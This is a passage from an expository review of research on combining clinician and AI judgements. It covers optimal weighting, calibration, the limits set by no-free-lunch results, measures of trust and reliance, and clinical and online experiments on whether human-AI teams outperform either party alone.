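Some patients do worse under complementarity in this model. In scenario 3, the average error for patients in the second regime rises from 0.35 grades with doctors alone to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues conclude that at least one group always does worse than it would with the human alone, but their proof shows only that at least one group does not gain. In the earlier example of an AI that struggles with blurred images, patients with blurred images received the clinician's decision, so they neither gained nor lost.

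### Errors that cancel

Donahue and colleagues assume that the combined loss lies between the two individual losses. They motivate this with a rule that interpolates between two predictions, but an interpolated prediction can be more accurate than both. For example, if a tumour measures 20 mm, the AI estimates 24 mm and the clinician estimates 18 mm, their average of 21 mm is closer to the truth than either estimate. Averaging estimates with a constant weight can therefore outperform both the AI and the clinician, although averaging their losses can't.

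Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives the best constant weight when the loss is squared error. In terms of the two parties' errors, the human's weight should be

(mean squared AI error − mean product of the two errors) / mean squared disagreement,

or the nearest limit if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Ferrario describes the result geometrically. The human's disagreement with the AI has to point against the AI's error, and it has to go far enough in that direction. This is equivalent to requiring that the mean product of the errors be smaller than each party's mean squared error. If it is, some average of the two beats both parties, and if it isn't, the best choice is to use one party alone.

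Suppose two tumours measure 20 and 30 mm, and the AI estimates 24 and 33 mm, so its mean squared error is 12.5. The table pairs the AI with three hypothetical clinicians.

| Clinician's estimates (mm) | Clinician's squared error | Mean product of errors | Best human weight | Combined squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 27 | 6.5 | −8.5 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 23, 32 | 6.5 | 9 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 28, 36 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |

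The first two clinicians are equally accurate, but only the first is a useful partner for the AI. The second clinician's estimates lie between the AI's and the correct values, so averaging them with the AI's would only make them less accurate. The third makes the same errors as the AI, but larger.

Ferrario illustrates the condition with a model that predicts Californian house prices and with synthetic "human" predictions placed at chosen angles and distances from the model's. The results agree with the algebra, but they don't show how often real experts disagree with an AI in a useful direction.

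Ferrario also argues for comparing the team with whichever party is better on each case, a stricter benchmark than the usual one of whichever party is better on average. Under squared error, the best weight is the same for both benchmarks. A rule that picks one of the two answers can never beat the stricter benchmark, even if it picks the right one every time. Under standard measures of loss, neither can a rule for yes-or-no questions whose probability always lies between the two inputs. Adding log-odds can beat it, since two independent opinions of 80% become 94%.

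Ferrario recommends this standard for high-stakes work such as diagnosis, where errors on individual cases matter. It helps detect good answers that a team had but didn't use. But a clinic can't choose "the better party on each case" instead of the team, because it would need to know the right answer to tell which party was better, so the usual standard is the relevant one for deciding whether to use the combination.

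### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

The best weight depends on how the two parties' errors go together, which neither party's own record reveals. One might hope that a clinic could do without this information if both parties gave calibrated probabilities, since each would then signal when it was unsure. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule can guarantee even a much weaker result than complementarity on this basis. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

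- There are two possible answers, and the measure of success is the share of cases that the rule gets right.
- Each party gives a calibrated probability for every case. Alone, it would choose whichever answer it considers more likely.
- The rule is deterministic and uses only these probabilities.
- The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of cases.

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. If the favoured party says exactly 50%, the rule may choose either answer but must choose the same one every time. Any other rule can do worse than both parties on some distribution of cases.

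Their proof includes a method for constructing such distributions. Applying it to a clinician and an AI gives the following example of 32 patients, half of whom have the disease.

| Patients | Truth | Clinician's probability | AI's probability | Rule's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 25% | 80% | disease |
| 1 | diseased | 25% | 100% | disease |
| 12 | diseased | 100% | 80% | disease |
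| 3 | diseased | 20% | 75% | no disease |
| 12 | healthy | 20% | 0% | no disease |
| 1 | healthy | 0% | 75% | no disease |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the clinician gives four patients a 25% chance of having the disease, and one of them has it. The AI gives fifteen patients an 80% chance, and twelve of them have it. Each party alone is right for 28 of the 32 patients. The last column shows the decisions from adding the log-odds. Averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party would give the same decisions, which are right for only 26 patients.

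The rules fail because a probability that is calibrated on its own may not be calibrated once the other party's opinion is known. The AI's 80% is correct on average over fifteen patients, but the three to whom the clinician gives 25% are all healthy. Adding log-odds would be the best rule if the two judgements were conditionally independent, but here they are far from independent.

Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that complementarity is not guaranteed, even for rules that have a calibrated probability for every case. It is still possible, and the combinations of people and image classifiers that Kerrigan and colleagues tested were more accurate than either party. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes the theorem differently, as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules that consider only the parties'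 overall accuracy.

The theorem allows one exception. A clinic can let one party decide and let the other override that decision only when the other is completely certain, since a calibrated party that says 0% or 100% is never wrong, while one that says 95% can be. Relaxing one of the theorem's assumptions can also restore a guarantee. Conditional independence helps, as the log-odds formula showed, but a clinic can rarely count on it. Peng and colleagues therefore mainly emphasize learning from past cases that include both judgements and the true answer. With enough such records, the clinic would learn that patients rated 25% and 80% are healthy and those rated 20% and 75% are diseased, and could get all 32 right.

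This example is contrived. The second group has the disease, yet the human and the AI both give it a lower probability of disease than the first group. No rule that treats a higher probability from either party as evidence of disease could classify both groups correctly, so even a fitted logistic regression with positive weights would fail.

Some changes to the assumptions protect against doing worse than both parties without guaranteeing a better result than either. If the clinic tossed a coin to decide whom to follow, its expected accuracy would be the average of the two parties' accuracies, so it would never be below the worse party's or above the better party's. Peng and colleagues note that averaging probabilities gives similar protection under squared loss. They leave open whether complementarity is achievable "for free" under other losses, and whether the theorem extends to more than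 two answers.

Incomplete joint information can still be useful. Byun and Wilder found safe adjustments for a forecaster who knew only bounds on the AI's quality and on the shared error. The form of the human's input also matters. Nalisnick and colleagues show that even an ideal formula for combining a person's answer with a model's probabilities can be miscalibrated with respect to everything the person knows. One remedy is to calibrate the model within groups defined by what both parties can see, but if this worked perfectly, the model would already contain the person's knowledge and combining the two would add nothing.

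### Counting corrections

Campagner and colleagues give a test that a clinic can apply to its own records. It requires the human's first judgement, the AI's output, the final decision and the correct answer. Each case falls into one of eight patterns, written as three digits for the human, the AI and the final decision, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The table includes counts from two of the clinical studies they analyse. In one, medical professionals interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), and in the other, they used a scale called UCEIS to rate the activity of ulcerative colitis on endoscopy videos.

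| Pattern | Campagner and colleagues' name | ECG | UCEIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | detrimental reliance | 168 | 182 |
| 001 | beneficial under-reliance | 1 | 52 |
| 010 | detrimental self-reliance | 102 | 345 |
| 011 | beneficial over-reliance | 71 | 174 |
| 100 | detrimental over-reliance | 12 | 141 |
| 101 | beneficial self-reliance | 71 | 494 |
| 110 | detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 15 |
| 111 | beneficial reliance | 415 | 2,933 |

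Some rules change nothing when the human and the AI agree, so patterns 001 and 110 never occur. Under such a rule, the final decision can be right where the AI was wrong only in pattern 101, and wrong where the AI was right only in pattern 010. It therefore beats the AI exactly when 101 is more common than 010, a condition Campagner and colleagues call *Human Correction*. Similarly, it beats the human exactly when 011 is more common than 100, which they call *Algorithmic Correction*. For these rules, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. If the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction is enough, because a decision that beats the AI must also beat the human.

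People sometimes depart from an answer on which they and the AI agreed, so Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version. The final decision beats both parties exactly when

101 − 010 > 110 − 001, and

011 − 100 > 110 − 001.

The right-hand side is the net harm from changing agreed answers. In the ECG study it is 0 − 1 = −1. The first inequality fails, since 71 − 102 = −31, while the second holds, since 71 − 12 = 59. The final decisions should therefore beat the professionals but not the AI, and the counts of correct answers confirm this. Out of 840 answers, the professionals got 498 right on their own and the AI got 588 right, while 558 of the final decisions were correct.

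In the UCEIS study, both inequalities hold because the left-hand sides, 494 − 345 = 149 and 174 − 141 = 33, are greater than the right-hand side, 15 − 52 = −37. Out of 4,336 answers, the professionals alone got 3,583 right and the AI got 3,467 right, while 3,653 of the final decisions were correct.

The same test applies to a formula. In the earlier example with 700 images, the rule overruled the AI only on the 200 blurred ones. If the errors on these are independent, the clinician is right and the AI wrong 60 times, and the reverse is true 30 times. The difference of 30 equals the rule's advantage over the AI, 625 correct answers against 595.

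The inequalities follow from arithmetic, so no data could contradict them, and they can't predict whether a new team will succeed. They are useful for finding where a team went wrong. The ECG team's problem was that on 102 occasions people kept a wrong answer after the AI had given the right one.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the test to seven datasets. In all of them, clinicians judged first, then saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and how often clinicians who were wrong adopted the AI's right answer.

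| Study | AI | Human alone | AI alone | Final | Kept right answer | Adopted right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| ECG | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
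| Endoscopy, UCEIS | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The final decisions beat both the clinicians and the AI in the last three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

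The counts don't support that explanation. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, a higher share than in two of the three successful studies. They did worse than the AI because they relied on it too little, also keeping most of their wrong answers when it was right.

A stronger AI does make complementarity harder, simply because the person is right less often when the two disagree. The ECG professionals were right and the AI wrong in 83 cases, and the AI was right and they were wrong in 173. Leaving aside cases of agreement, the final decisions could beat the AI only if people were more than 2.1 times (173/83) as likely to keep their own answer when it was right as when it was wrong. They kept 86% of their right answers and 59% of their wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.5. In the UCEIS study, where the humans were stronger, the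 required ratio was 0.8, which people could meet even if they kept right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Campagner and colleagues describe the studies as illustrations rather than a controlled test. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, and both studies with a real one are among the three successes, so the effects of the kind of AI and its relative strength are hard to separate. The decisions also aren't independent. The X-ray study had 84 combinations of orthopaedist and image (7 × 12), but its counts add up to 288 decisions.

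The design also can't separate the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of a second look. In the UCEIS study, the final decisions included 70 more correct answers than the first judgements. Of these, 37 came from cases where the clinician and the AI had both been right or both been wrong, so following the AI's answer can't explain them. A comparison group that judged each video twice without an AI would show how much of the improvement people could have made by themselves.

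## How people weight AI advice in practice

When a person sees the AI's output and then makes the decision herself, no formula sets the AI's weight, so researchers have to infer it from how far she moves. For estimates of a quantity, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a clinician estimates that a tumour measures 20 mm, the AI estimates 30 mm, and she settles on 23 mm. She has moved 3 mm of the 10 mm between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20 mm and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure. The weight of advice is the AI's weight in a linear average of the two estimates, since 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23.

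Psychologists first used the weight-of-advice measure to study advice from other people. The average in those studies is typically about 0.3, as Love, Gronau and colleagues note in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024). An average can hide different habits. A clinician who copies the AI in 30% of cases and ignores it in the rest has the same average as one who always moves 30% of the way toward the AI's answer.

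The measure also works badly for probabilities. Suppose the clinician puts the chance of disease at 80%, the AI puts it at 70%, their evidence is independent and the prior is 50%. Bayes' rule gives 90%. If she settles on 90%, her weight of advice is (90 − 80)/(70 − 80) = −1. Researchers usually replace negative weights with 0, so they would record that she ignored the AI, even though she used its advice ideally.

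For yes-or-no questions, the counterpart is the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.

### What averaging costs

Love and colleagues asked 89 people, about half students and half online workers, to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display of coloured pixels. In most trials, participants then saw a recommendation before giving a second estimate and learning the right answer. The 105 trials were divided into three phases. The recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth in the first and last phases, but only within 10 points in the middle one.

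The table gives the average errors in percentage points. The last column gives the weight that would minimise squared error, calculated from these figures assuming that people's own errors follow a bell curve. The two sources' errors were independent because the computer placed each recommendation at random around the truth.

| Phase | First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Best weight |
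|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

People weighted poor advice about right but gave good advice only about half the weight it deserved. In the first phase, copying the recommendation would have halved people's final error. A weight of 0.57 on the advice keeps 43% of a person's own error. Here that portion alone is 1.3 points, which is more than the advice's error.

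Averaging is a good habit when two sources are similarly accurate. If their errors are independent and unbiased, a 50/50 average is more accurate than the better source as long as the worse source's mean squared error is less than three times the better one's. In the first phase, it was about 20 times as large. The final estimates were more accurate than both sources only in the middle phase, when the advice was less accurate than the participants' own estimates.

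Trust also recovered slowly. When the advice became accurate again, its weight rose to 0.46, still below the original 0.57. The participants' own estimates had improved by then, but that improvement would justify lowering the weight by only about 0.01. Love and colleagues suggest that one bad recommendation is enough to disprove the belief that advice is always close to the truth, whereas a good one is compatible with the belief that the quality of advice varies.

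Love and colleagues use "simple averaging" in their title to mean that people move a constant proportion of the way towards the advice, not necessarily half. They compared this pattern with two others, in which people give advice either more weight or less weight the further it is from their first estimate. The constant proportion was the most common strategy, fitting best for 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the last. It fitted best in both phases for only 36 people, so fewer than half the participants clearly kept to it.

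Giving advice a constant weight makes sense if the adviser's quality is constant. If an AI sometimes breaks, people should give its surprising outputs less weight, but participants hardly did so. On the first trial with poor advice, before any feedback had shown it was poor, the average weight fell from 0.59 to 0.50, and the statistical evidence for even this drop was weak.

The experiment used one simple visual task with immediate feedback, which is rare in clinics. Nobody told the participants that the advice came from a computer, although Love and colleagues assume they worked this out. In more recent evidence, the ChatBench workers described earlier also underweighted AI advice, giving language models less than a third of the Bayesian weight, measured in log-odds.

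### Stated trust and switching

Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for measuring how far its advice shifts their judgements, though it is easier. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office, and 298 completed the study. Each participant judged whether 15 real students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 11 of the 15. Half of the participants saw its answer immediately, and the other half had to record their own answer first. Afterwards, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire.

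Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's and, among those who answered first, with the switch rate. Differences in stated trust therefore account for only about 6% of the differences in each behaviour. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI, but they relied on it as much as the others did.

The two behavioural measures correlated at 0.70, but agreement again overstated reliance. Participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases but switched to its answer in only 35% of disagreements.

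Measuring the switch rate requires asking people for an answer before they see the AI's, and this can change what they do. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first makes people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Spillner and colleagues instead found that answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong AI answer by nearly 60%. Every participant in their study saw the same four wrong answers, so this estimate may not hold for other cases. If it does, a clinic that collects first judgements to estimate its weights should let the formula make the final decision instead of handing the case back to the clinician.

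Another study reports a strong link between stated trust and behaviour, using group averages. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after every decision, and report correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 with the switch rate in the next one. They grouped the decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual people and cases. Both results can be true, because a rating of 9 may predict more switching than a rating of 3 across hundreds of decisions and still be a poor predictor of whether one clinician will rely on the AI more than her colleague does.

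Trust questionnaires also have problems. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most widely used one on 1,485 people and found that it measures trust and distrust separately, although its designers had intended a single scale. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether asking people about trust affects how much they then depend on an AI. Srinivasan and Thomason checked for this effect in their own experiment and found none.

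### Too much reliance or the wrong cases

A person who relies on AI badly may follow it too often, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Even an accurate measure of reliance doesn't show which mistake she is making. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing her with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and must also choose between her answer and the AI's.

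Their framework uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following whichever party is better overall.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision maker's score when she chooses the better party case by case.
- The *constrained benchmark* is her score if she has to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.
- The last score is the real person's own.

The *reliance loss* is the drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is the drop from the constrained benchmark to the person's own score, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person's and the AI's judgements could gain.

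For example, suppose a clinician and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 50 cases with clear images and 30% of the 50 cases with blurred images. Always following the AI gives 45 + 15 = 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Following the AI on the clear images and the clinician on the blurred ones gives 45 + 35 = 80, which is the benchmark.

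The clinician follows the AI in 60 cases, but she ignores image quality, so 30 of the images are clear and 30 are blurred. She is right 52 times. An ideal decision maker who had to follow the AI 60 times would do so on all 50 clear images and 10 blurred ones, and would be right 76 times. The reliance loss is 80 − 76 = 4 decisions, and the discrimination loss is 76 − 52 = 24 decisions.

Following the AI in 50 cases is ideal only for someone who can use image quality to tell the cases apart. She follows it in 60, so a trainer who looked only at the reliance level might tell her to follow it less. But if she cut back to the ideal level and still ignored image quality, her score would fall to 50. Unless she learns to tell the cases apart, she should follow the AI every time.

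Counting her mistakes would not help either. She accepts 24 wrong answers from the AI and rejects 24 right ones, so her over-reliance and under-reliance appear to balance. This is why Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The person making the decision cannot know at the time whether the advice is right.

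They applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision maker gained little from their answers, so the experiment was unsuited to testing whether a team could outperform both the AI and people working alone. In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI of similar ability. The participants beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, reliance was indeed too high, but almost all of the loss came from poor discrimination.

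In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Measured on a common scale, people did better when they gave probabilities than when they gave yes-or-no answers. This result favours asking people for probabilities if a formula will use their predictions.

The benchmark may be too high. Nearly every case in these experiments was unique, and Guo and colleagues' main calculation lets the ideal decision maker learn from the same cases she is scored on. She therefore knows the right answers in advance, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and say that it supported the same conclusions. For estimates of a quantity, the benchmark is too low, because it allows only a choice between two answers, and an average of the two can be more accurate than either.

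### Estimating who is more likely to be right

One way to help people distinguish good AI advice from bad is to tell them, case by case, whether they or the AI are more likely to be right. Showing them only the AI's confidence is not enough, because they also need to know their own chance of being right. For example, someone with a 50% chance of being right should follow an AI even if its chance is only 60%.

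Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated how likely a person was to answer each question correctly. Participants predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each first answered 20 questions alone. The system fitted a set of decision rules to these answers, and the participant edited the rules until they matched how she thought she decided. For each new question, the system applied her rules to similar past cases with known answers and calculated how often the rules were right, giving more weight to the most similar cases.

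The researchers tested three uses of this estimate. The first showed participants their own and the AI's estimated chances of being right. The second made participants answer before seeing the AI's recommendation when their estimated chance was higher than the AI's. The third withheld the recommendation in those cases. Of the 293 people who completed the experiment, 289 passed the attention checks, leaving 56 to 59 in each group. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

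| Group | Accuracy | *p*-value against AI confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | – |
| AI confidence only | 72.0% | – |
| Both chances displayed | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Order changed | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Recommendation withheld | 75.4% | 0.078 |

All three groups did better than the AI and the people who worked alone. The improvement came from accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, while agreement with its right answers didn't clearly change. The gains were modest, since the best method added only about one correct answer per person, out of 20 questions answered with the AI, compared with showing the AI's confidence. Only that method's improvement was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

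Many people also disregarded the estimates. Of the 59 who saw both chances, 19 said they followed the party with the higher one, while 15 said they ignored the figures. Some doubted that a system could judge their ability at all. A trust-weighted rule would avoid this problem by using the estimates directly. But participants made the final decision in all five groups, so the experiment can't show whether such a rule would have been more accurate.

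### Assistants that respond to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's newer experiments changed the assistant's behaviour when a user's trust was very low or very high. Laypeople answered school science questions in one task, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from their symptoms in the other. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI. Most groups had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

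Doctors made worse decisions when their trust in the AI was very high or very low. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The assistant therefore displayed a short explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5. This reduced rejections of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, it displayed reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Giving explanations in every case helped less, and always giving supporting explanations made doctors less accurate.

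A 10-second pause before the final decision also helped laypeople when their trust was high, but a message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not help when their trust was low. In a further test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, 30 people used the adaptive version and 30 used the ordinary one. When trust was very low or very high, final accuracy in disagreements was 67.8% with the adaptive version and 58.4% with the ordinary one.

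These percentages cover only decisions where the user first disagreed with the AI and their trust was extreme, so the effect across all decisions is smaller. The comparison is also less reliable than random assignment would normally make it, because the assistant's behaviour affects later trust. The low-trust decisions in the two groups may therefore come from different sorts of people or different stages of the session.

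The thresholds also don't account for the AI's quality. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may not be a problem if the AI is much more accurate than the user. In that case, an assistant that argues against its own advice whenever trust exceeds 8 would talk people out of good decisions. A better trigger would be the gap between trust and trustworthiness, but this requires the AI's track record and a measure of the user's trust.

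People's trust in an AI is hard to estimate without asking them. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from the history of each session, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy. On new sessions, the estimates had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with people's ratings of their trust, and none of the methods reliably identified low or high trust. An assistant that adapts to trust would therefore have to keep asking users for ratings.

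### The overall record

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of the older experiments, covering 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Effect sizes measure differences in performance in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be averaged. Combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better on average than people working alone, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes.

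*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a typical example of a disappointing team result, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better than their better member alone when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. The pixel experiment shows how this can happen. People who give every adviser a moderate weight benefit from one that is somewhat worse than they are, but lose much of the benefit of a far better one.

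Losses were more common in decision tasks and gains in content-creation tasks, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. It may also make teams look slightly worse than they are, because each experiment identifies the better party from its own results, and luck will sometimes have raised that party's score.

Newer evidence hasn't overturned the result. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents find the studies, extract the data and update the analysis as new experiments appear, with little human involvement. It estimates that teams fall short of the better party by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals from the two analyses overlap, so this doesn't show that teams have become worse. The shortfall could have grown if AI systems improved faster than people's use of them, but mistakes by the agents that extracted the data could also affect the estimate.

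Experimental design may explain some of the shortfall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the studies behind the 2024 result and notes that most gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Studies that told participants the right answers had somewhat better results, though the paper calls this finding tentative. In the pixel experiment, feedback let participants adjust to changes in the advice, but they still gave good advice too little weight after dozens of trials.

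These averages include many online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, so evidence from professionals matters. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they had contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them. The radiologists made both of the errors in Kong and colleagues' model. Compared with Bayes' rule, they trusted the AI's evidence too little and neglected its correlation with their own.

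Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since similarly called for a clear separation between the roles of AI systems and radiologists, in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The experiment supports their case against letting radiologists decide how much weight to give the AI, but a formula that combined the radiologist's and the AI's separate judgements and corrected for their overlap would also avoid these errors.

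## Calibrating the AI's confidence instead

Suppose that when an AI gives a 99% chance of disease, the patient has it only 94% of the time. A clinic can keep the raw output and give it a trust level below 1, or it can calibrate the output by correcting the figure to 94% before anyone uses it. Calibration is appealing because accurate probabilities seem to make a separate trust level unnecessary, since the AI's own confidence then determines how much each output counts.

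### One constant with two meanings

One standard method is temperature scaling, which Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe alongside several alternatives. It divides a model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature:

calibrated log-odds = AI's log-odds / temperature.

For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling is the same operation as the scaled log-odds formula, with *t* = 1/temperature. Correcting 99% to 94% requires a temperature of 1.67, or a trust level of 0.6. Whoever calibrates the AI fits the temperature to past cases with known answers, just as a clinic can fit *t* to a track record.

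A clinic should therefore not correct the AI's overconfidence twice. If the vendor has already applied a temperature of 1.67 and the clinic then sets *t* to 0.6 because it remembers the AI as overconfident, the log-odds shrink to 36% of their original size. The 99% becomes 84% instead of the correct 94%.

The match is exact only when the prior is 50%. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease and the AI also returns 10%, so its output adds no evidence. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.6 would still raise the probability to 21%. Platt scaling, a related method, avoids this problem by adding a constant after the multiplication. If the constant is 0.4 times the prior log-odds, the output stays at 10%, and the result is the same as multiplying the AI's log-likelihood ratio by 0.6.

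Calibration corrects the confidence the AI reports, while a trust level corrects how much weight a particular person gives it. In the earlier example of a shared blood test, the AI's 80% accurately summarised the test. A clinician who had already seen the result should have given the 80% no weight, but a colleague who hadn't seen it should have given it full weight, so no single temperature could have suited both of them.

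People also apply their own discounts. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes a standard model in which a person raises the AI's likelihoods to a power α. On the log-odds scale, α multiplies the AI's evidence, so it is a trust level that the person applies without choosing it. If α is 0.5, the person treats a perfectly calibrated 90% as 75%.

### Why a calibrated AI can still mislead

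Calibration holds on average over a group of patients, and a person with information the AI lacks may be able to separate the higher-risk patients in that group from the lower-risk ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 60% chance of disease and 60 of them have it, so the AI is calibrated. Before seeing the AI's output, the clinician was fairly confident that 50 of them had the disease and doubtful about the other 50. But only 25 of the first 50 have it, compared with 35 of the second, perhaps because a feature that worries her matters less than she thinks. If treatment is worthwhile only above a 60% chance of disease, the clinic should treat the patients she doubted and not the ones she was confident about, which nobody who takes confidence as a reason for treatment would do.

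Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, restate a general form of this argument that they first made in 2023. They consider a rational person who becomes more willing to act as either her own confidence or the AI's rises. Even with a calibrated AI, she may never find the best policy, and what she loses depends on the maximum alignment error:

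the largest value of P(disease | *a*, *h*) − P(disease | *a*′, *h*′), where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

Here *a* and *a*′ are levels of the AI's confidence that the patient has the disease, and *h* and *h*′ are levels of the person's. The error is positive if disease is more common in one group of patients than in another group where both confidence levels are at least as high. Human-alignment is perfect when the error is never above zero. In the example, the error is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The 32 patients constructed from Peng and colleagues' proof have an error of 1, the largest possible, although the AI and the person were both calibrated.

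The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence. The AI would then return 50% for the patients the clinician was confident about and 70% for the others, and treating every patient above 60% would be right. The clinic has to record the clinician's confidence before she sees the AI's output, and it needs enough past cases at each confidence level.

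A trust-weighted rule with positive weights has the same limits as the rational person in the argument, because raising either the human's or the AI's log-odds always raises the weighted total.

### The card game

To test whether alignment affects real decisions, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran an online game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their answer. Each point was worth £0.12, and participants lost a point for a wrong final guess.

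The AI was calibrated by design, because each level of AI confidence covered two piles of cards, one with more red cards than the AI's figure implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the cards shown were biased towards the AI's figure. When a pile had fewer red cards than the AI's figure implied, participants tended to see too many red cards, so at a given AI confidence the more confident participants were often looking at the pile with fewer red cards. A fourth group saw cards with the same bias but received AI figures that the researchers had multicalibrated using data from 302 other participants.

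| Cards displayed | AI's figures | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI | original | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the AI | multicalibrated | 0.12 |
| Biased away from the AI | original | 0.10 |
| Unbiased | original | 0.06 |

The outcome was how often people's final guess matched the pile's majority colour. When the first guess was wrong, this rate was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two best-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. Multicalibration raised this rate by only 2 points, whether the first guess was wrong or right, and the evidence for an increase after wrong first guesses was weak.

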